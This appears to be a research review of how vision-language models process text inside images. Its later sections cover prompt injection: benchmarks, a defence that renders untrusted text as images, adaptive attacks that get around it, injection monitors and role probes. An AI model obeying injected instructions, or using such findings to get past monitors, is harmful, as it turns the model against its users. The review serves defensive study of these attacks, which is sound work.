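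Their training experiment is better evidence. They collected a model's correct solutions to typed problems, paired each with an image of the same problem, and trained the model to write that solution from the image. After training on about 7,000 GSM8K examples, Qwen3-VL solved 92.7% of the test problems in image form and 94.1% in typed form. Training on MMLU questions instead also reduced the gap between the two forms on GSM8K, from 62.9 to 8.6 points, so the benefit was not specific to maths.

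In another version, Sun and colleagues trained only the image encoder, and accuracy on images rose to 85.3%. The language model was unchanged, so it must already have been able to solve most pictured problems once the visual vectors prompted it to reason. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that training may also have improved other things, and they have not fully proved that short reasoning causes the gap.

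*Same Content, Different Answers* (Van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) gives partial support. It prompted 15 models to reason step by step in every condition, and analysed only the questions whose images a model had transcribed perfectly. On a variant of GSM8K, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL solved 84.4% of typed problems and 82.1% of pictured ones. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, the same model solved only 19.5% of typed GSM8K problems and 24.8% of pictured ones. Whether the model reasoned in both conditions or, apparently, in neither, it made little difference if the problems were typed or pictured.

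But prompting did not close the gap in every model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite solved 79.4% of the typed problems and 50.5% of the pictured ones, and Microsoft's Phi-4 solved 76.5% and 54.5%. Even the most consistent model, GPT-5-mini, had some failures of this kind: of the questions it could answer in at least one form (typed, pictured or mixed), it failed 8.7% in another. Some of this inconsistency may be ordinary variation, since models can also answer two typed versions of a question differently.

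### Fonts and real pages

The look of the text can matter as much as the change from tokens to pixels. Sun and colleagues found that changing the font alone altered accuracy by up to 47 percentage points. Imitation handwriting lowered accuracy the most, while white-on-black text and typewriter-style fonts had little effect. Most models kept their accuracy at half the original resolution, but it fell quickly below that.

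Van Sprang and colleagues found that colour and resolution affected performance but font did not. Sun and colleagues measured accuracy, and they attribute the conflict between the two studies partly to van Sprang and colleagues' focus on whether answers agreed across forms of the same text. Sun and colleagues also used a different handwriting font, which may have been harder to read.

Models do not always do better with typed text than with images of it. GPT-5.2 scored 51.9% on questions about scientific papers when given the typed text and 77.3% when given images of the pages. Sun and colleagues suggest that models have seen many such pages in training. The figures on the pages may also have helped, since their main text says that questions depending on figures or tables were excluded, but their appendix labels the same scores as coming from such questions. Neither explanation accounts for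 the whole gain, because rendering the text plainly as an image also gave a score of about 70%. On questions about Wikipedia passages, GPT-5.2 did worse with images, scoring 71.7% compared with 97.5% for typed text.

### Typed words, pictured words and pictures of things

Putting a whole problem into an image changes many words at once and may also change how a model responds. *TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) keeps most of each MMLU question typed and replaces only some words or phrases, such as "cards", "aces" or "gas tank", with generated pictures of the things they name. The test has 1,516 questions with an average of 4.6 pictures each.

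Another AI model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, helped filter the questions. A question was kept only if the model answered the typed version correctly, failed when the chosen words were removed, and succeeded again when captions of the pictures replaced them. The pictures therefore contain information that matters for the answer and that a model can recover, at least in principle.

All 42 models that Hua and colleagues tested did worse with pictures than with typed words, by 4.2 to 47.4 percentage points. In a group of nine models, the average loss was 13.5 points with one picture and about 20 points with more. To check whether the extra visual tokens caused the loss, the researchers restored the typed words and added blank white images of the same size. They also replaced each picture with an image of the written word, which allows typed text, image text and depicted objects to be compared within the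 same questions. The table gives percent accuracy.

| Model | Typed word | Typed word, blank images added | Image of the word | Picture of the thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.4 | 98.3 | 97.6 | 92.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.0 | 98.1 | 97.6 | 90.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.5 | 93.5 | 91.7 | 88.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.5 | 92.3 | 90.6 | 76.1 |
| Qwen3-VL, 4 billion, reasoning version | 88.9 | 89.0 | 87.6 | 78.0 |
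| Qwen3-VL, 4 billion | 70.7 | 71.4 | 69.0 | 52.3 |
| InternVL3, 78 billion | 94.3 | 93.8 | 87.3 | 68.5 |
| InternVL3, 1 billion | 50.2 | 49.3 | 29.7 | 28.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, 7 billion | 71.0 | 70.2 | 31.5 | 30.1 |

Adding blank images changed each model's overall accuracy by at most one point, and the average effect stayed close to zero as more were added. In the first seven models, replacing a typed word with an image of the word lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 7.0 points, and replacing that image with a picture of the object lowered it by another 3.3 to 18.8 points. For these models, an image of a word affects the answer much more like the typed word does than like a picture of the object does.

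The last two models lost nearly all their performance as soon as the words became images. They may have read the words badly, or they may have been unable to follow a sentence with images in the middle. Hua and colleagues placed all the blank images before the question, so the results with those images don't show which explanation is right.

Part of the extra loss from pictures of things comes from ambiguity, since a picture can suggest several words. Two people who had to choose the intended concept from four options were right about 90% of the time. If a reader misidentified each picture independently 10% of the time, they would make at least one mistake in nearly 40% of questions with 4.6 pictures ($1-0.9^{4.6}\approx 0.38$). This estimate overstates the problem, because the surrounding text often helps and not every picture affects the answer. Even so, the loss is not purely a measure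 of how differently a model encodes objects and words.

Prompting models to reason step by step reliably shrank the gap in maths but not this one. Training did reduce it. The reasoning version of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL lost 10.9 points, compared with 18.4 for the ordinary version. After Hua and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL on 116,722 prompts in which pictures replaced some of the words, it lost 16.7 points, compared with 26.8 after training on the same prompts in typed form. They caution that training on pictures of objects may not carry over well to reading. That would make sense if a model has to learn to link typed words to pictured objects partly separately from linking them to images of text.

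### Moving the question into the picture

In *Cure or Poison?*, Wang, Wang and Cai (2025) added a white strip below each photograph and wrote the user's question on it, such as whether the photograph contained a certain object. The 1,000 questions came from the most difficult part of POPE. The table shows percent accuracy and, in brackets, how often each model answered "yes".

| Model (7 billion parameters) | Typed question | Typed question, blank strip | Question typed and in image | Question in image only |
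|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 80.2 (32) | 80.5 (33) | 83.0 (38) | 84.3 (38) |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 84.0 (62) | 84.0 (62) | 64.0 (82) | 55.0 (99) |
| InstructBLIP | 74.4 (53) | 75.0 (53) | 63.2 (68) | 54.0 (99) |

LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP tended to describe the picture instead of answering the question in it, so in the last condition they also received a typed instruction to answer the question. Qwen2.5-VL scored 82.1% with the same instruction.

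Wang and colleagues attribute the different effects to the image encoders. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP use encoders from CLIP or closely related to it. In 35 pictures, patches over the writing attended unusually strongly to themselves in CLIP's last layer. Qwen's encoder gave similar vectors for the pictures with and without writing. But the language models and their training also differ, so this comparison does not isolate the encoder's effect.

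A typographic attack could explain much of the pattern. A question such as "Is there a backpack in the image?" puts the word "backpack" into the image, and CLIP treats written names as evidence of objects. This would explain why LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" more often even when it also had the typed question. Qwen2.5-VL also answered "yes" more often, but from a starting rate of only 32%. If half of the objects were present, its scores imply that it correctly reported about 72% of them, up from 62%, and wrongly reported about 4% of the absent ones, up from 2%. Its apparent improvement may mostly reflect a greater tendency to answer "yes". Writing the name of a different object on the strip would test this.

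Qwen2.5-VL also did better on a task without object names. When the instruction to describe a picture was in the image, 24.7% of its descriptions mentioned an object that wasn't there, compared with 32.3% when the instruction was typed. Wang and colleagues suggest that using a single input channel brings the model's image and text vectors closer together, and they measured a 12% smaller distance between pictures and their captions. But the model wrote different captions in the two conditions, which may explain the smaller distance.

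### A shared code for the task

Internal vectors can show whether two forms of input lead to the same code, even when the answers differ. An early test used task vectors. When a language model sees examples such as "Greece : Athens" and "Italy : Rome", the vector at the last colon comes to represent the task, here naming the capital. Luo, Darrell and Bar (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, which first appeared in 2024, tested whether a task vector from typed examples also works for pictures:

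$$h_{l}^{t}=f(p_{\text{text}}^{t}),\qquad y=f_{\text{patch}}(x_{\text{image}}\mid h_{l}^{t})$$

The model first processes typed examples of a task, and the researchers save the vector from one layer. They then give the model a new picture without any examples, insert the saved vector at the same layer, and record the answer.

Over six tasks, the VLM Idefics2 gave the right answer for 1% of pictures without a task vector and 51% with one derived from typed examples. When the researchers instead put the typed examples before the picture, the model was right 18% of the time, because it often described the picture rather than doing the task. It had formed a usable task vector from the examples but had not applied it. Vectors from the text-only model underlying Idefics2 worked equally well, so these task representations must come largely from language training.

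Luo and colleagues found that a typed instruction, such as a request for the capital city of the country, produced a task vector about as effective as one from five examples. Image examples produced similar vectors. In the middle layers, the logit lens decoded the vectors from both typed and pictured capital-city examples into words such as "headquarters" and "cities". Task vectors clustered by task, while the vectors for the images and words in the examples stayed apart. The images showed things rather than written instructions, so the results show that a task's representation can be independent of the form of the input, but not that text in an image activates it.

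*Same Task, Different Circuits* compares typed problems, such as the sum "56 + 14", with the same problems written on a white image. The model uses mostly different components for the two versions, with an average overlap of 18% over five tasks. When the researchers swapped components between versions, those that process the typed question or produce the answer still worked, but those that process the image or the typed data did not. Different components can therefore do equivalent work, and the two versions are processed differently mainly at the positions that hold the content.

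### Where the forms meet

CLIP's image encoder represents written words and the objects they name in similar ways only in its last layers. Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, trained classifiers on photographs of objects at each layer and tested them on pictures of the objects' names, then did the reverse. Recognition of photographs began to improve sharply about 40% of the way through the network, and recognition of written words at about 60%. Classifiers trained on one form began to recognize the other only after 90%.

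They also compared each photograph with its correct name and with a similarly spelled word, such as "horse" and "house". In the early and middle layers, the photograph was about equally similar to both. In the deepest layers, it was more similar to the correct name, so the match there depends on more than spelling. Image encoders of similar size trained without captions recognised both words and objects but did not connect them. A much larger one, with 7 billion parameters and more training images, connected them to some extent. Captions therefore help a great deal but aren't strictly necessary.

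The verbalization lens showed that visual vectors already carry much of this meaning when they reach the language model. Typed tokens take in their context only over several layers. *LatentLens* reports that by layer 4, a typed token's similarity to its own starting vector is often below 0.4, while image tokens change little. At the input, image tokens most resemble typed tokens from later layers. In *Process then Retrieve*, a small study of Google's PaliGemma, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) copied image vectors from layers 2 to 4 into layers 15 to 17 and found that the output hardly changed.

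This difference in timing may help explain why studies disagree about when images and text align. *Same Task, Different Circuits* found that image tokens came to resemble the matching typed tokens only in later layers. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) reports much earlier alignment in Gemma 3. Its method adjusts an image until its vector points the same way as the vector of a typed concept, such as "Jupiter". Even at layer 1, more than half of the resulting images showed recognisable features of the target animal, activity or season.

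The two findings are compatible if images and text share directions for meaning but occupy different regions of the space. Suppose the first number in a vector marks the form of the input and the second marks its meaning:

| | Apple | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Typed | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |
| Image | (5, 1) | (5, −1) |

The vectors for the two apples are 5 units apart, while those for the typed apple and the typed car are only 2 apart, so the vectors cluster by form. But a component that uses only the second number in each vector treats both apples alike. Image and text vectors evidently don't have to be close for a model to read. Suharitdamrong and colleagues found that the two never merged in designs that supply images layer by layer, and such models can still read.

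Having similar vectors for an image and its matching text may still help. Van Sprang and colleagues found that models gave more consistent answers when their vectors for matching images and text were more similar relative to mismatched pairs. That is a correlation across models, but *Same Task, Different Circuits* reports an intervention that closed about a third of the accuracy gap between pictured and typed tasks by copying image vectors from later layers back into earlier ones. The later vectors were more like those of typed text, and copying them back gave the model more layers in which to use them. Extra processing of the image may also have contributed to the improvement.

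For single words, the meaning that capable models extract from pixels is nearly as useful as the meaning of a typed token. Replacing one with the other lowered scores by less than two points in six of the nine models that Hua and colleagues compared. The remaining differences lie in how the network processes the content before the image and text representations converge, and in what the model does afterward, such as reasoning at length or answering at once. A model may therefore respond differently to the two formats even when it extracts the same meaning from both. For example, it could extract the full meaning of a sentence in an image without producing the task vector that the same sentence would produce if typed in a prompt.

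## Whether models obey instructions written in images

To test whether a model treats a sentence in a picture as a request, researchers have to show it an instruction that the user has not asked it to carry out. Most comparisons of typed text and image text do not test this, because the user wants the model to use the words in the image. Security researchers use the term "prompt injection" for an instruction that someone plants in content a model should only read, such as an email or a web page.

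### The official rule

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave and ranks sources of instructions by authority. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by system messages from OpenAI, messages from developers who build products on the model, messages from users, and default guidelines that context alone can override. Tool outputs, quoted text and images have no authority of their own. If a picture contains an instruction, the model should treat it "as information rather than instructions to follow".

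A user or developer can permit a model to follow instructions in an image by typing a request such as "Follow the steps on this sign". Permission can also be implicit, as when someone asks a coding assistant to add a feature and normally wants it to follow the instructions in the project's README file. For tool outputs, where the user's wishes may be unclear, OpenAI wants the model to ignore instructions unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk, and ask before doing anything with serious side effects.

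The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, already had nearly the same rule for images. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI introduced a version organised around five values in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026) compared it with the previous version in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged the two "philosophically and practically similar".

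The rule is an aim that OpenAI acknowledges its production models do not yet fully meet. Under it, a model should ignore injections in both image text and quoted typed text, so the rule cannot explain why a model would obey one form more often than the other.

### One instruction in each form

Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, gave six VLMs 21 pairs of harmless but incompatible instructions, with one instruction typed and the other in an image. The pairs asked for different one-word replies, a sentence about a cat or a dog, capital or small letters, or French or German. The typed and image instructions had the same framing, and there was no system prompt.

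The researchers first presented each instruction alone. All six models followed it almost every time, in either form, so they can reliably follow instructions written in an image, unlike older models such as LLaVA-1.5.

The conflict test presented each pair of instructions in four arrangements, varying which instruction was typed and whether the typed text or the image came first. With 21 pairs and five repetitions of each arrangement, each model gave 420 answers. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged whether each answer followed the typed instruction, the one in the image or neither. All six models followed the typed instruction more often than the one in the image. The ratio was about two to one for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 300 to one for Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.6. Zhang and colleagues call this preference the modality gap.

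The figure of 300 is imprecise. Suppose that $T$ answers follow the typed instruction and $I$ follow the one in the image. Since $T$ and $I$ cannot add up to more than 420, a ratio of $r=T/I$ implies

$$I\le\frac{420}{1+r}$$

Kimi-K2.6 has a ratio of 300, so $I$ is at most 1.4. The model therefore followed the image about once, and one more such answer would have halved its ratio. Claude Haiku 4.5 has a ratio of 2, so $I$ can be as high as 140, and the model may have followed the image in up to a third of its answers.

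A model that obeys an instruction in an image sent alone may be making a sensible guess about what the user wants, rather than giving images authority. OpenAI wants its models to make such guesses, for instance when a user sends only an error message or a photograph. A typed instruction makes the guess unnecessary. The official rule also requires models to follow the typed instruction, so the conflict test alone cannot show whether they have learned a rule about authority or just a habit of acting on typed words.

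### Turning untrusted text into pictures

If models are less likely to obey instructions in an image than typed ones, turning untrusted text into an image should weaken prompt injections. Zhang and colleagues built a defence called Pictionary on this idea. It converts documents and tool outputs into pictures of black text on a white background before the model receives them, but leaves the user's request and the system prompt as typed text. It does not look for attacks or remove anything.

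They tested ten VLMs on two benchmarks. In the first, DirectInject, the user asks the model to summarize a document and answer three questions about it. The document also contains an instruction to use an unrelated tool, a program the model can run by writing a structured command. Pairing each of four documents with each of 14 such instructions gives 56 cases. An attack succeeds if the model calls the tool, even with the wrong details.

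The second benchmark, AgentDojo, simulates agents, which are models that use tools to complete a task over several steps. The tasks involve banking, office work, travel and the messaging service Slack. The injection arrives in a tool's output, and the attack succeeds only if the agent achieves the attacker's exact goal. The researchers used 130 cases.

They ran each case with seven fixed attack texts. The table shows the percentage of cases in which at least one attack worked.

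| Model | DirectInject, typed | DirectInject, image | AgentDojo, typed | AgentDojo, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 14.3 | 0.0 | 14.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75.0 | 0.0 | 29.2 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 96.4 | 58.9 | 60.8 | 22.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.4 | 7.1 | 50.8 | 12.3 |
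| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 | 64.3 | 32.3 | 23.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2 | 55.4 | 83.1 | 41.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0 | 46.4 | 90.0 | 49.2 |

Attacks never succeeded more often when placed in an image than when typed, and they succeeded less often against almost every model that was vulnerable to typed attacks. On DirectInject, no image attack worked against the Claude and GPT models, while Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still called the attacker's tool in more than half of the cases.

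Without an attack, every model answered all the questions about the documents correctly in both typed and image form, so the lower rates on DirectInject do not come from an inability to read the pictures. On AgentDojo, an attack would count as a failure if the model tried to carry out the injection but miscopied an account number. Zhang and colleagues therefore also counted attempts with wrong or missing details. This raised GPT-5.4 mini's typed rate from 29.2 to 32.3% and its image rate from 7.7 to 12.3%, so most of the difference remained.

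The choice of attacks may still have favoured the defence. The researchers picked the seven texts from more than 30 candidates because they worked most consistently. If they tested the candidates as typed text, the selection would favour wording that suits typed attacks. Context also matters, since no attack on AgentDojo succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 with its default prompt in the reported trials. This was often because the model would not make payments when details were missing. For the main tests, the researchers told it in the system prompt that it had enough information to act and should not ask for clarification.

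### Attacks adapted to images

Testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks can make it look stronger than it is, because a real attacker can adapt to the defence. Zhang and colleagues therefore used three kinds of adaptive attacker. One used reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, to find short additions to existing attacks. Another was an AI agent that wrote whole attacks, observed the results and revised them. The third was seven human experts, who worked for 144 hours in total at a cost of about $20,000 and submitted 2,894 strategies. Of these, 386 worked against at least one model in one of the two forms.

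For the banking tasks in AgentDojo, the researchers then pooled the attacks and tried each of them on six models, as typed text and as an image. For model $m$ and form $c$, they measured

$$\mathrm{ASR}(m,c)=\frac{100}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{some attack } a\in A \text{ succeeds on } p\big]$$

Here $P$ is the set of cases and $A$ is the pool of attacks. The bracket equals 1 if any attack works on case $p$ and 0 otherwise. This is a severe test, because ten attacks that each work on a different tenth of the cases have individual success rates of 10% but a pooled rate of 100%.

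| Model | Typed | Image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3 | 11.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3 | 31.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0 | 97.8 |

Rendering text as an image protected Claude Haiku 4.5 in most cases and did almost nothing for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The paper reports 45 cases for all models, but the percentages for the Claude and GPT models match whole numbers out of 42, the number of cases the human experts attempted. With either total, the change is about one case each for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were already hard to attack with typed text, so rendering could help them less. The figures don't show a clear modality gap for either model under adaptive attack.

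The results also show that Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite looked safer with the fixed attacks partly because those attacks were better suited to typed text than to images. On DirectInject, additions found by reinforcement learning for typed text succeeded in 92.9% of cases when typed, but in only 14.3% when shown as images. Additions tuned for images succeeded in 56.1%.

For GPT-5.4 mini, the same method reached 86.7% with typed text and only 1.0% with images, even after tuning for images. On AgentDojo, however, attacks that the AI agent had developed as typed text worked better on tool outputs shown as images than attacks it had developed as images, succeeding in 21.3% of cases for GPT-5.4 mini compared with 4.0%. A failed search for attacks on images is therefore weak evidence that none exist.

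Zhang and colleagues also compared Pictionary with three defences that detect, delete or rewrite suspicious text. On DirectInject, three attacks found by the AI agent had a pooled success rate of 82.1% against an unprotected GPT-5.4 mini. DataFilter, the best of the other defences, reduced this rate to 32.1%, and Pictionary reduced it to 3.6%. They tested every defence against the same attacks, so the comparison does not show how well each would work against an attacker who knew which defence was in use.

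### When every character matters

Rendering a page as an image preserves its meaning better than its exact spelling. The models copied at least 97.2% of words correctly from pictures of AgentDojo pages. The rate was lower for words containing a digit, an @ sign or part of a web address, falling to 92.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 92.5% for GPT-5.4 nano. The models often added or dropped zeros in long account numbers.

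Such errors made little difference on a benchmark of customer-service conversations, where success fell by 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points when every tool output was an image. They mattered more on SWE-bench Verified, where a model repairs real software by editing its source code. The table gives results on 100 of these repairs, including the percentage of editing commands that failed because the model misquoted the existing code.

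| Model | Repairs completed, typed | Repairs completed, images | Failed edits, typed | Failed edits, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 65 | 65 | 3.8 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66 | 56 | 12.9 | 36.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66 | 57 | 0.8 | 37.4 |

A single missing underscore in a function's name is enough to make an edit fail. The model can try again, which helps explain why completed repairs fell less than the failed edits suggest. With 100 repairs per model, a drop of nine or ten could be partly due to chance, but the increase in failed edits makes it likely that some of the drop is real.

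When Zhang and colleagues drew each output as one tall image, the text of long outputs could become too small to read, and the service that runs Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected many of the images. On seven tasks with long outputs, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite completed 83% of runs with typed text, 20% with one tall image and 70% with several pages. Attacks succeeded 1% of the time with either kind of image. A low attack success rate is therefore weak evidence that a model resists injected instructions, unless the model can also complete its assigned task with the same image.

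Images also use more tokens than short text. Across the customer-service and software tests, rendering raised the cost of a task by about 26 to 55%.

### Speech and page design

Zhang and colleagues repeated the DirectInject test with speech to see whether the effect is specific to images. A speech program read the untrusted documents aloud, and the models received the recording without a transcript. The attack success rate was lower with speech than with typed text, falling from 27.3% to 1.3% for GPT-Audio mini and from 50.5% to 15.8% for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus. The service that runs the Qwen model blocked one of the typed attacks before the model received it, so the real difference for that model may be larger.

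Both models still answered most of the questions about the spoken documents, so the weaker effect of injections outside typed text is not limited to vision. In both experiments, though, the injected words reached the model through an encoder, whereas typed words enter as vocabulary tokens. The results don't show whether this difference matters in itself or only because models learned to follow instructions mainly from typed examples.

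The design of an image also affected whether models obeyed the text in it. Zhang and colleagues placed the same untrusted text on a plain page, on a drawing of a blackboard or inside a mock page of search results. In three models (Grok 4.3, Qwen3.6-plus and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite), attacks succeeded 6 to 8 points less often with the search-results design than with the plain page. The words and the form of input were the same in each case, so obedience depends on more than whether text is typed or pictured. The models may have obeyed less often because search results look like material to read, but the designs also differed in colour and layout, which the researchers did not test separately.

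### What training contributes

Language models first learn to predict text and are then trained to carry out requests, a stage often called instruction tuning. Zhang and colleagues suggest that most of this stage uses typed requests, while images appear mainly as things to describe or answer questions about. If so, instruction tuning should increase obedience to typed injections more than to injections in images.

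They tested this on four open models, each before the second stage (base) and after it (tuned). The table shows the percentage of attacks on DirectInject that succeeded. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Typed, base | Typed, tuned | Image, base | Image, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 | 9.5 | 26.2 | 0.0 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 | 2.4 | 69.0 | 0.0 | 4.8 |
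| InternVL3.5, 1 | 14.3 | 90.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| InternVL3.5, 38 | 50.0 | 57.1 | 2.4 | 4.8 |

The typed rate rose more than the image rate in every model, and much more in two of them. In the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, the typed rate rose by 66.6 percentage points and the image rate by 4.8. In the smallest Qwen3.5, however, the increases were 16.7 and 11.9 points. The largest InternVL3.5 already had a wide gap before tuning. Zhang and colleagues conclude that tuning amplifies the gap but may not be necessary for it. They note that the comparison is correlational, because the second stage changes many things at once.

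The low rates for images may partly result from the models' trouble reading them. The researchers report only how often these eight models called the attacker's tool, not whether they could read the text in the images. Small models are the most likely to have trouble, and the 1-billion-parameter InternVL3 did much worse with images of words than with typed words in the TokenSwap tests. Low rates in base models are also hard to interpret, since a base model may recognise a request but lack the training to write a valid tool command.

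In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained three open models to answer requests shown only as images. They started with 14,973 harmless typed requests whose answers a program could check, for example by testing whether they had the required format. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model answered the typed requests, and the researchers kept the 12,379 answers that met every requirement. They then turned the requests into images and trained the three models to give those answers. None of the training examples contained an attack.

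After this training, injections in images succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often in all three models. The training changed only the language model and kept the image encoder and connector fixed, so a given picture still produced the same vectors at the language model's input, and the language model had learned to respond to them differently. This suggests that those vectors already contained enough information for the model to recognise a request, and that whether it acts on the request depends at least partly on processing in the language model.

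The experiment does not show that training on images specifically caused the increase, because the researchers did not train matching models on the same requests in typed form or measure typed injections afterwards. The models may have become more obedient in general, or better at reading. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that the modality gap is a fixed property of images, and new training data could shrink it without anyone intending to.

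Models can also be worse at refusing harmful requests when they appear in images than when they are typed. This is compatible with the modality gap because refusing harmful content and following instructions are separate behaviours, and both can be weaker for images.

### Agents that read screens

Some agents use screenshots to decide where to click or what to type. These agents already receive web pages and messages as images, so rendering the text as an image adds no protection. Zhang and colleagues exclude attacks on these agents from their defence and did not measure how often they succeed, but they cite two earlier benchmarks, VPI-Bench and WASP, as evidence that the threat is real.

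Their results give two reasons to doubt that the modality gap would keep these agents safe. First, the gap is relative, and even with every tool output in an image, fixed attacks succeeded in 41.5% of AgentDojo cases for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 49.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Second, a screen-reading agent has to act on what is on the screen, so its training includes many examples in which words in an image determine the next step. Zhang and colleagues expect such training to reduce the gap, as their own fine-tuning appears to have done.

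The AgentDojo rates don't estimate how often screen-reading agents would obey injections. A plain page of black text is easier to read than a crowded screen, and the mock search page shows that the design around a sentence can change how often models obey it. A realistic test would give one agent the same injection in a screenshot and in the page's typed contents, with the same task and tools, and check that the agent could read the sentence in both forms.

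An agent that reads a screen has to work out which of the instructions on it the user has authorized. Knowing that they came from an image rather than typed text is not enough. A user who asks the agent to complete a form by following the directions on the screen gives those directions some authority, but gives none to an advertisement in the same image. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the model to follow an internal web page that an attacker has altered. The model should still question the suspicious steps and ask the user to confirm them.

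Software outside the model can limit the damage when an agent wrongly follows text in a screenshot. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends that application code check every tool call against what the user has authorised, and that a person approve payments, data exports and destructive actions. These checks apply whether or not the model treats the text as an instruction.

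### What happens inside the model

The evidence on obedience comes from models' behaviour and from the effects of training. No published study appears to have traced an instruction in an image through a model's activations to the point where the model follows or ignores it, so several explanations for the modality gap remain possible. A model might not encode a pictured sentence as an instruction unless the context calls for one. It might encode typed and pictured instructions the same way but give the pictured ones less weight. Or it might mark the pictured text as coming from a source without authority, which researchers could examine with probes for the role a model assigns to each piece of text.

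The conflict test limits where some models can choose between an instruction in an image and a typed one. In most language models, each position can use information only from earlier positions, so if the image comes first, the vectors over the image are the same whether or not a typed instruction follows. Kimi-K2.6 almost always obeyed a lone image, but when there was also a typed instruction, it followed the image about once in 420 answers. The image came first in half of those tests. If the model's attention works this way, the typed instruction must have changed the outcome of the image-first tests at later positions, without altering what the model had encoded over the image. This is an inference from the model's design, and nobody has measured it.

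Researchers could look for the change with activation patching. They would give a model only an image containing an instruction it obeys, then give it the same image followed by a conflicting typed instruction. They would copy activations from the first run into the second at the positions just before the answer. If the model switched to the instruction in the image, those activations would encode which instruction to follow. A control with two typed instructions would show whether the same components resolve any conflict between instructions or only conflicts that involve an image.

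An instruction in an image might be active inside a model without affecting its answer, so detecting the instruction's internal representation would not be enough to show that the model will obey it. *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for objects. The researchers added the internal direction for a concept while a model processed photographs without that concept, blank white images or random noise. On white images, the intervention strongly activated the concept inside the model, but the model did not name it. The researchers attribute this to a check against the visual evidence, though the result does not establish that such a check exists.

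## Monitoring and editing how image text is used

A monitor for a screen-reading agent could check whether a screenshot contains text, what the text says, or whether the agent is treating it as an instruction. Text is easy to detect, for example with the gate that looks for unusually large outputs from CLIP's attention heads, and ordinary transcription recovers the words. It is much harder to tell whether the agent is treating the text as an instruction, but this determines whether a prompt injection works.

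### Why the presence of text is a poor alarm

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 screenshots, of which 9,900 contain text and 10 of those contain an injection (invented figures). A perfect text detector would flag all 10 injections, but also 9,890 harmless screenshots. Only about 0.1% of the flagged screenshots would contain an injection, which is no better than picking screenshots at random.

For any detector, the share of alarms that are real is

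$$P(\text{injection}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{p\,t}{p\,t+(1-p)\,f}$$

Here $p$ is the share of screenshots with an injection, $t$ is the share of injections that the detector catches, and $f$ is the share of harmless screenshots that it flags. Suppose one in 1,000 screenshots contains an injection, and the detector catches 80% of injections and flags 1% of harmless screenshots. Only 7% of its alarms would then be correct. Catching every injection would raise this to 9%, while flagging only 0.1% of harmless screenshots would raise it to 44%, even if the detector still caught only 80% of injections. A useful detector must therefore almost never flag ordinary buttons, prices and notices.

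False alarms also add up over a page. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combined five text filters, flagging a text if any one of them did. This combination flagged 2.5% of harmless comments and issue reports. Pages held 6.7 of these on average, so about 15.5% of harmless pages would set off an alarm if the errors were independent. Many studies cannot estimate the false alarm rate because, as *MPIDetector* (2026) points out, existing test sets typically contain attacks but no harmless requests.

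### Role probes

Chat models receive typed text inside tags that mark its source, such as the user or a tool. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) developed role probes to measure which source a model internally assigns to a piece of text.

A probe trained on real conversations could not isolate the effect of the tags. User messages have user tags, but they also sound like questions and requests, and the probe might learn either. Ye and colleagues therefore took passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one in five different tags: system, user, the model's reasoning, the model's answer and tool output. The words were identical in all five versions, so a linear probe trained to name the tag could learn only how the tag had changed the activations. For a token $t$ with activation $h_t$, the probe gives a score they call Userness:

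$$\text{Userness}(t)=P(\text{user}\mid h_t)$$

The other four sources have equivalent scores.

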